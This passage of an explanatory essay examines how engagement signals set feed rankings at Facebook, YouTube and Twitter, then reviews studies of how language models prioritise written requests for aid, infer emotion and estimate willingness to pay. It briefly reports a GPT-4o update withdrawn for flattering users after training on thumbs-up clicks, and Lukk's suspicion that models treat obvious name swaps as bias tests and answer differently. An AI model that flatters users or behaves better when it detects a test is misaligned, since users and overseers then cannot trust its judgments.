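Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for an event reply. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

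Digital Trends' *Facebook is changing the way it ranks posts* reported in 2017 that Facebook already gave reactions more weight than likes. To leave a reaction, a user has to hold down the like button and pick a face, and according to the article, Facebook took the extra time as a sign that she cared more. This makes a reaction a costly signal, though it takes only about a second longer than a like.

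Staff had little more than a month to choose the 2018 weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more the recipients would post. A comment's 30 points therefore partly reflected its value to the person who received it, which is weak evidence of how much the commenter wanted to see similar posts.

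### How one weight reorders two posts

Suppose that Facebook has two posts to show a user, a friend's wedding photos and a political article, and predicts the following.

| Action | Weight | Wedding photos | Political article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Love reaction | 5 | 2% | 0% |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0% | 10% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 1% |
| **Score** | | **0.70** | **0.85** |

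The article comes first because its angry reactions add 0.50 to its score. If Facebook cuts the weight of anger to 1.5 and leaves the other weights alone, the angry reactions add only 0.15, the article's score falls to 0.50, and the wedding photos come first. The order changes when the weight of anger crosses 3.5, although the user's predicted behaviour stays the same.

An angry reaction may show that a user feels strongly, but she could be angry at the events in the article, its author or Facebook for showing it to her. In every case, the formula treats the reaction as a reason to show her more similar posts. When another user asked for a "dislike" button, Zuckerberg answered that people could use the angry face, but doing so would have made similar posts more likely to appear.

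A ranking formula can include signs of dislike. The code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, a request to see less of something −74 and a report −369.

### Cutting the weight of anger

Before the launch, an employee asked colleagues whether counting each reaction as five likes would fill the feed with controversy. They replied that it might, and that the company was working to avoid promoting posts designed to bait people.

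By late 2019 the company had lowered the weight of a reaction to four points, still the same for every emoji. That November its researchers found that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on political misinformation and low-quality news than on other political posts. Some staff objected that treating emojis differently meant passing judgement on people's emotions. The company first lowered the weight of all reactions, leaving anger at 1.5 points. In September 2020 it approved new weights of 0 for anger, 1 for "haha", "wow" and "sad", and 2 for "love" and "care".

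Staff also considered how the weight for angry reactions would look to the public. A document from July 2020 records them asking the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend. The Washington Post reported that, after Facebook cut the weight to zero, the company's data scientists found that people saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before. If so, giving weight to angry reactions had added little that users wanted.

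Facebook's spokespeople replied that the company had done significant research and tested several versions before the launch. They also said the 2018 change was not a sharp break, because the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account. One of them, Andy Stone, told Hagey and Horwitz that political divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed.

### From clicks to minutes to stars

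YouTube had met a similar problem earlier. At first it favoured videos that people clicked on. Viewers click after seeing only a title and a picture, so uploaders could gain recommendations by making these misleading. In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, the minutes people spend on a video. A misleading video that viewers leave after ten seconds gains very little watch time. Cristos Goodrow, an executive responsible for YouTube's recommendations, later wrote that views fell by 20% immediately after the switch.

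A minute spent watching one video can't be spent on anything else, so watch time is harder to obtain than clicks. Like queueing, though, it gives more influence to people with more free time. It also favors longer videos. Suppose a viewer wants to know how to fix a tap. If one video shows her in three minutes and another makes her wait until the twelfth, the second earns four times as much watch time for the same answer.

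YouTube later began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos they rated four or five as "valued" watch time. Few people answer, so the company trained a model to predict how everyone else would have rated the videos.

These ratings are as easy to inflate as Ana's 9, but a viewer has less reason to do so. Ana wanted to outvote her neighbours, while a viewer's ratings mostly affect her own recommendations. If she gives five stars to a dull video, she will be recommended more like it.

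OpenAI has also had trouble with users' clicks. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, because it flattered users. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals it trained on, and concluded that this had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

### Watching more and gaining less

People also keep watching when they would rather stop. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user's impulses often determine whether she watches the next item, but how much she benefits from the session depends on her considered preferences. The platform wants her to benefit but observes only how much she watches.

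Suppose a worthwhile video is worth 5 to a user, and watching any video takes time that would be worth 2 to her if she spent it on something else. Once the worthwhile videos run out, she keeps watching for a while on impulse, though these videos are worth nothing to her.

| Feed | Worthwhile videos | Watched on impulse | Total watched | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
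| More tempting | 10 | 14 | 24 | 2 |
| Better | 15 | 5 | 20 | 35 |

Both changes to the original feed increase viewing. A platform that chose by watch time would pick the more tempting feed, which gives her almost no net benefit. If it then made that feed slightly more tempting, so that she watched 16 videos on impulse, her net benefit would fall to −2. In a calmer moment she would see that she was better off without the service and delete it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that viewing can climb steadily until users suddenly quit, so a platform may get no warning from its own figures.

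Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, and the results suggest that impulse matters a good deal. When participants could limit their own future screen time, many did so and used their phones less. Using a model fitted to the results, the researchers attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems. That share depends on the model, but participants' choice to set limits is good evidence that some people would like to use their phones less than they do.

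One response, proposed by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues in 2024, is for platforms to learn from when users return, since opening an app the next day is less of a reflex than watching the next clip. Habit can also bring people back, so this helps only partly.

### What Twitter showed and what its users wanted

The gap between impulse and considered preference should show up if researchers ask people about posts that a ranking formula picked for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users about such posts in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

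Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and hid the page so they couldn't read ahead. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked participants about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because each participant judged both sets, differences in taste between people can't explain the results.

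| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with latest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking did slightly better than the latest tweets overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what people wanted. It did worse on political tweets, where it also favoured anger the most. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking served the preferences people revealed by their behaviour better than the ones they stated.

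The study's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated about twenty tweets one after another, whereas real users skip most of what they see. They may also have given answers that made them look good, as party supporters do when they pay lip service to their party's policies. Someone who enjoys reading insults may tell a researcher that she doesn't want to see more of them.

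The researchers then ranked tweets by these answers, scoring each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and took each person's top ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Some people, on reflection, seem to want to read criticism of their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of non-hostile tweets, the list was less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

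This exercise used about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's formula had picked. A platform could choose from far more, including polite tweets by opponents.

### Testing other rankings on live feeds

In January 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, described an experiment that changed which videos people saw on Reels, its short-video service. It had asked viewers, as they scrolled, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matched their interests. Its existing rules for guessing people's interests from their behaviour were right only about 48% of the time. The engineers trained a model to predict the survey answers and added it to the ranking. High ratings and total engagement each rose by about 5%.

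This fits the better feed in the table, where viewing and benefit rise together, and suggests that a platform can sometimes increase both. But the evidence is limited because Meta tested its own product and judged the change partly by the same survey answers it had trained the model to predict. A small rise in engagement could also come from either more worthwhile videos or more tempting ones.

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X (formerly Twitter) feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The extension, which worked without the platform's help, moved posts hostile to the other party down for some people and up for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel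 about two points colder.

Piccardi and colleagues ranked posts by their likely effect on society, without asking volunteers what they wanted. Milli's audit suggests that what people want can conflict with what is good for society, since her participants were content to read attacks on their opponents. Measuring more accurately how much people want a post cannot settle how far a platform should follow their wishes.

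### Which signals deserve the most weight

Likes seem a better guide to what people value than clicks, so it is tempting to give them more weight. Milli, Pierson and Garg show that this can be a mistake. In their model, a platform ranks two items, one of which the user values more. A signal is faithful if its score tends to be much higher for the better item. It is noisy if the platform predicts it badly, as it may when an action is rare and there is little data to learn from. The best weight for each signal is proportional to

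faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

Suppose that likes have a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, while clicks have a faithfulness of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The best weight for clicks is then five times the weight for likes, even though likes are four times as faithful. The platform puts the better item first 74% of the time with likes alone, 76% with clicks alone, 78% with equal weights and 83% with the best weights. Noise helps explain why Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on their ratings, which were much scarcer.

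The researchers tried the method on data about roughly 70 million links shared on Facebook. Weights that allowed for noise gave users more value than weights that ignored it. They also reduced misinformation, though the researchers had not aimed for this.

The model also lets each item's publisher spend effort on raising a signal without improving the item, for example with a misleading title. Publishers put more effort into signals with larger weights, and they halve their effort on a signal if it becomes twice as hard to manipulate. Both publishers make the same effort, so the order of the items doesn't change. The user loses nothing, but the publishers waste their effort. A platform that cares about publishers should therefore give more weight to signals that are hard to manipulate, while one that cares only about users can ignore how easily signals are manipulated.

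That last conclusion assumes that the publishers are equally good at manipulation, since otherwise the better manipulator will move up, and that manipulation leaves the item as valuable as before. Publishers who adapt to a formula by writing angrier posts break the second assumption, because users then have worse posts to choose from.

### Publishers who provoke and users who click a lot

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new formula rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other. If every comment was long enough to count, the comments were worth as many points as 480,000 likes, or 144,000 if they were all between strangers.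 Peretti said that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind.

Political parties told the company much the same. Facebook's researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Each party had to keep up with the others, like the three neighbours who all end up writing 10.

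This is better evidence of exaggeration than most of the earlier cases, because the people involved admitted it and gave the formula as their reason. It still relies on their word. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and political parties have an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks. One research firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but that was over 15 months following clashes about Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier anyway. Facebook's own data at least show that provocation brought more clicks. According to a memo from November 2018, links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative, and so did links to other popular publishers.

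A publisher gives up little besides its reputation by provoking people, or it can buy fake engagement instead. In 2019 researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Latvia paid companies €300 for fake activity on several social networks. They received about 3,500 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers, at roughly half a cent each. About four fifths were still online four weeks later.

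Platforms respond by giving less weight to the signals that are easiest to produce. Some sellers on Facebook, for instance, offered a discount code to people who commented "Yes" under a photo. In 2020 Facebook stopped counting single-character comments and deleted comments. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists internal documents that include a plan to exclude bullying, posts that beg for engagement and "excessive" comments from the measure.

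People who comment a lot may be sincere. Ten enthusiasts who each write five long comments under a post generate 1,500 points, more than a thousand people generate by each leaving a like. A company that judges changes to its feed by total points will favour changes that suit the ten, who may just have more time or enjoy arguing. Models also learn more about people who click more. Giving every user the same total number of points would remove heavy users' advantage but, like a fixed budget of votes, would hide who cares more.

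Ordinary users inflate signals on purpose when they have something to gain. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (Wang and Zaman, 2016) describes people on the dating app Tinder, especially men, who say yes to everybody to get as many matches as possible. This makes the people they approve look more popular than they are. In 2015 Tinder limited how many people free users could approve, and later that year it added a "Super Like", which free users could send only once a day.

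## Written pleas for help: what a language model reads into emphatic wording

Charities and public agencies receive more requests for money and housing than they can meet, and researchers have begun to test how language models would sort them. To give priority to the people with the most at stake, a model would have to judge the stakes from what they wrote, but a writer can make the same hardship sound mild or unbearable. Tinder limits how many Super Likes its free users can send, but people asking for help can write "desperate" as often as they like.

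### Dividing $10,000 among written requests

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 language models written requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote 75 requests by hand after studying 1.3 million real appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe, then turned them into 600 by adding names that suggest a particular race and gender. The 75 come in sets of five, and the requests in a set have the same opening and closing paragraphs and differ only in the explanation of the hardship. In one set, a tenant who needs a car to get to work is two months behind on rent.

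| Cause of the hardship | What the tenant writes |
|---|---|
| None given | I have no reliable transport |
| Circumstances | An accident wrecked my car |
| Own choice | I put off having the engine checked, and the car broke down |
| Stigmatised | I got a drink-driving charge and had an accident |
| Stigmatised, with redemption | The same, but I take responsibility and have started counselling |

Each model did three tasks:

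- In the rating task, it saw one request and gave it a priority from 1 to 5.
- In the ranking task, it saw two, four or five requests together and put them in order of priority.
- In the allocation task, it saw the same groups and divided $10,000 among them.

When the five versions of a request competed with each other, an equal share would have been $2,000. On average, the models gave the person who blamed circumstances $469 more than the person who blamed her own choice, who got $691 more than the person with a stigmatised cause. Taking responsibility and seeking help added another $795 on average, or about $590 without Grok 4.20, which added $3,508. The order was the same in the ratings and rankings for almost every model.

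Names mattered much less. When requests differed only in the name, most models divided the money equally almost every time. When the requests also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, the gaps averaged $121 by race and $102 by gender. The direction also depended on the task, since the models rated Asian applicants slightly higher than white ones but ranked them slightly lower. Lukk suspects that models recognise the obvious version as a test for bias. Equal shares may also be the right answer when only the names differ, but that would not explain the gaps that appear when the comparison is harder to spot.

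The tenant who drove drunk faces the same eviction as the one who had an ordinary accident, and the request gives no sign that either needs the money more. The models responded to blame, giving the two versions sums that differed by about $1,160 on average. Surveys have long found that the public judges welfare claimants in a similar way, and Lukk doubts that models should copy those judgments.

### A few words in the instructions

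For some of the requests, Lukk also changed the instructions without changing the requests. In one version, Lukk told the models to favour whoever "would benefit most from receiving the funds", which Lukk calls need. In another, the models were told to favour whoever was "most deserving of support", which Lukk calls merit. The table gives the median across models.

| Instruction | Circumstances compared with own choice | Extra money for redemption |
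|---|---|---|
| Funding priority only | $165 | $100 |
| Need | $280 | $433 |
| Merit | $381 | $467 |

These medians come from groups in which every request described a different situation, which helps explain why they are smaller than the averages above.

Naming merit more than doubled the gap between hardship from circumstances and hardship from one's own acts, which makes sense because blame bears on what people deserve. Why naming need should also widen the gap is less obvious, since the tenants in a set owe the same rent. Perhaps it does so because the instruction asked about benefit, and a model may treat a tenant who neglected her car as more likely to fall behind again. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, point out that American homelessness services give priority to the households at greatest risk, while medical triage often favours the patients whom treatment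 would help most. An agency that writes "need" in its instructions without saying which of these it means leaves the choice to the model.

The dollar amounts therefore depend heavily on the instructions, and Lukk warns against treating them as fixed properties of the models. The ranking of the causes is more robust.

The experiment varied the wording of the instructions separately from the facts, but not the wording of the requests. Every applicant writes politely, in much the same tone, and thanks the reader. The results therefore show that the stated cause of a hardship affects how much money an applicant gets, but not whether adding "I am begging you" would. The redemption version comes closest to testing this, but it always pairs a new fact (the counselling) with a show of attitude (taking responsibility), so the results can't show how much of the extra money is due to each.

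### Inferring feeling from text

To give more weight to people who care more, a model would first have to infer from their words how strongly they feel. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, examined 2,025 text conversations in which online participants played a buyer and a seller arguing over a basketball jersey. The buyer had ordered it for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. Participants could earn up to $3 extra by getting what they wanted.

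The researchers had GPT-4o divide a score of 1 among seven labels for each message, such as 0.7 anger, 0.2 fear and 0.1 neutral. They compared the average anger score for each conversation with the frustration that participants reported afterwards. The correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.29 for an older model. GPT-4o's anger scores therefore account for about 30% of the variation in reported frustration, which makes them a rough guide.

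The questionnaire asked the participants, who were playing a buyer and a seller, how much frustration each side had expressed, which may differ from how much they felt. The researchers then averaged the two participants' answers. A buyer who was furious but stayed polite would look calm to the model and could truthfully report having expressed little frustration. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o and the participants roughly agreed about how heated a conversation was, but not that the model could tell which of the two people felt more strongly.

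An angry buyer may also care little about the refund, for example if she is angry because the seller called her a liar. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) used the same scenario in a later experiment. Before the dispute began, each human seller divided 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and the apologies. Sellers' bonuses depended on the points, so they had a reason to answer honestly. A researcher could check whether a model separates anger from strength of preference by testing whether it can infer those points from the conversation alone. No model could do this perfectly, because when the sellers stated their priorities again after the dispute, the average rank correlation with their first answers was only 0.58.

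### Emotional wording and correct answers

Most research on emotional wording tests whether it makes a model more accurate. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short sentence such as "I feel like crying over this mess" in front of questions from six standard tests. Across six emotions and three models, most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On school mathematics problems, for example, a DeepSeek model got 95.0% right without an emotional sentence and between 94.6% and 95.4% with one, depending on the emotion.

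The effects varied more on a test about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers strengthened "I am angry" to "I am very angry" or "I am extremely angry", or did the same for the other emotions. They tried this only on medical exam questions, which were among the least sensitive to emotion.

A model could solve an angry person's equations exactly as well as a calm person's and still send the angry person more money, so its accuracy on a test doesn't show how it sets priorities. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a model does well by ignoring how the user feels about it. When several people want the same money, there is no single right answer, and a claimant's distress may be a legitimate reason to help her first.

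A few results suggest that tone matters more when a model has to make a judgement. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which emotionally charged descriptions led models to punish unfair behaviour more harshly. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that model agents bargaining under a deadline closed more deals when every turn included a reminder to "act with urgency" than when they could see the exact time left.

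Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model*, tested how emotional remarks affect GPT-4o mini's factual accuracy and its feedback on users' work. The remarks changed its accuracy by about 2% or less. But when the user asked for feedback on an argument, a mathematical solution or a poem, encouraging remarks made the feedback more positive than usual in 61 to 73% of cases, while insecure ones did so in 22 to 27%. This is weak evidence, because the same model wrote the remarks, gave the feedback and judged how positive it was, and the researchers ran no significance tests. None of these three experiments involved several people competing for help.

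### Asking a model what someone would pay

A developer could ask a model to put a dollar figure on a person's preference instead of reading emotion. Software that books flights or finds apartments, for example, might give the model a user's description of what she likes and ask how much she would pay for each option. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) checks whether such figures agree with each other.

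Suppose a user describes her taste in flights, and the model estimates that she would pay at most $300 for flight A and $250 for flight B. Flight A costs $220 and flight B costs $180, so A would leave her $80 better off and B $70. In a separate conversation, the researchers then ask the model how much the price of B would have to change for her to be equally happy with either flight. To be consistent with its earlier figures, the model must answer that B would have to be $10 cheaper. If it answers that B could cost $15 more, it implies that she prefers B, which contradicts those figures.

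Ford and colleagues ran this test on 48 pairs of flights, apartments and hotel rooms with each of six models, asking each question 15 times to average out chance variation. The two methods disagreed by more than chance could explain in 42 to 88% of the pairs, depending on the model, and clearly favored opposite choices in 2 to 12.5%.

The researchers also searched for the set of dollar values that best fit all of a model's answers. For flights and apartments, this set missed by about 2 to 6% of the typical price. For hotel rooms, it missed by 19 to 45%. The difference can't be explained from only three kinds of product, and the hotel questions had a different structure.

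Casino players also gave prices that disagreed with their choices, so inconsistency alone doesn't make a model a worse judge than the user herself. Ford and colleagues didn't question people, and say that running the same test on both would show which is less consistent. Consistency wouldn't prove accuracy either, since a model's values could be coherent but reflect someone else's tastes. But a system that ranked users by inferred willingness to pay could put a different user first if the question were asked differently.

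### Who is misread

People differ in how much emphasis they normally use, as they do in how they use rating scales. "Any help would be appreciated" may come from someone in worse trouble than the person who writes "absolutely desperate!!!" A model that sees several messages from the same person could compare each plea with her usual tone, but it can't do this for someone who applies for aid only once.

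A model can also miss some emotions more than others. The older model that Rakshit and colleagues tested tended to label messages as joyful or angry. It classed "What if the shirt has been damaged?" as joy, while GPT-4o classed it as fear. The older model's fear scores had almost no correlation with reported frustration (0.03), compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o. This is only an indirect check, because participants didn't report how afraid they were. But an agency that relied on a model like the older one might respond to people who are angry about losing their homes and overlook people who are frightened.

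Two statements can use similar words to express opposite views. Some platforms for public debate turn each participant's statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and use the distances to guess what else that participant would support. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested this with 875 sets of three statements. One set began with the view that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. They had a language model write one statement with the same opinion in different words, and another with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words.

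Four common embedding models placed the statement with the same opinion closer in only 6 to 48% of the sets, which is worse than chance. They did better on real statements and votes, where they were right 58 to 65% of the time, because people who agree often use the same phrases. Someone who shares a group's view but not its vocabulary may therefore be counted with its opponents. Training on examples like these improved the results considerably. The study concerns which side people are on, but a system that gets someone's side wrong will also attribute the strength of their feeling to the wrong side.

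The best evidence on dialect comes from a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. As Lukk summarises it, language models described African Americans in positive terms when asked directly, but associated very negative qualities with them when only dialect indicated the writer's race. Training on human feedback seemed to widen this difference. Lukk's own experiment signalled race only through names, in standard English, so its small gaps are weak evidence about applicants who write in a dialect.

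None of these studies measured how models treat people writing in a second language, or people from cultures where polite requests are understated. Rakshit and colleagues warn that automated readings could lead to some groups being labeled angry and treated unfairly. They found little sign of this by gender or culture in their data, but all their conversations were in English.

A standard questionnaire removes much of the difference in style, because everyone answers the same questions, but it doesn't make a model's judgement reliable. Pokharel and colleagues gave models the answers that homeless households in St. Louis had given to official questionnaires, and had them choose which of two households should come first, over many pairs. The resulting rankings changed from one run to the next, differed between models and disagreed with the official vulnerability scores. They also predicted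 caseworkers' actual decisions less well than those scores, which were not very good predictors themselves.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can LLMs Rank?* that before an agency trusts such a ranking, it should check how often the model's choices go in circles, as some gamblers' did, and how closely two complete runs agree. A model can do well on one check and badly on the other. In their tests on homelessness and emergency-room cases, Llama went in circles least often, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. They acknowledge that a model that is biased in the same way every time would pass both checks. A model that always underrated plain writers, for example, would pass.

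### What it costs to exaggerate

An applicant gives up nothing by writing "I am begging you" instead of "please", and an assistant can write the stronger version, just as it can write a cover letter. If a model gave more money to stronger language, people would learn to use it, and their pleas would become as alike as the three neighbours' tens. Until then, people who wrote plainly would get less, because in a fixed fund every extra dollar for one applicant comes from the others.

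Lukk's results suggest that changing the story is a surer way to gain money. The tenant with the drink-driving charge could leave out that one detail, and her request would look like the one about an ordinary accident. Across all the sets, the difference between those two versions was about $1,160. If she admits the charge, she can add that she has started counselling, whether or not she has. These lies carry some risk because an agency can ask for a police report or a letter from the counsellor, whereas no document would show whether she is desperate.

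Only about 1% of the GoFundMe campaigns that Lukk studied mention a stigmatised cause such as drinking. People may be leaving such causes out, or few people with those problems may ask strangers for money online.

When a language model infers how much a user is willing to pay, her incentive to exaggerate depends on how the system uses the estimate. If an assistant is booking a flight with her money, she has no reason to exaggerate, because it might then buy a seat that costs more than it is worth to her. If the system instead compares users to decide who gets the last seat, and charges them all the same, saying "I'd pay anything" can improve her chances without raising what she pays.

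None of these studies tested whether people inflate their pleas when they know that a model will weigh them. Lukk wrote the aid requests, people in the disputes were addressing an opponent, and the emotional sentences came from researchers, volunteers and language models. A direct test would tell a random half of real applicants that a model will give more to those in greatest need, tell the rest that a lottery will decide, and compare how the two groups describe similar bills. To learn whether inflating a plea works, a researcher could add a sixth version to each of Lukk's sets, with the same facts as one of the others but much stronger wording.
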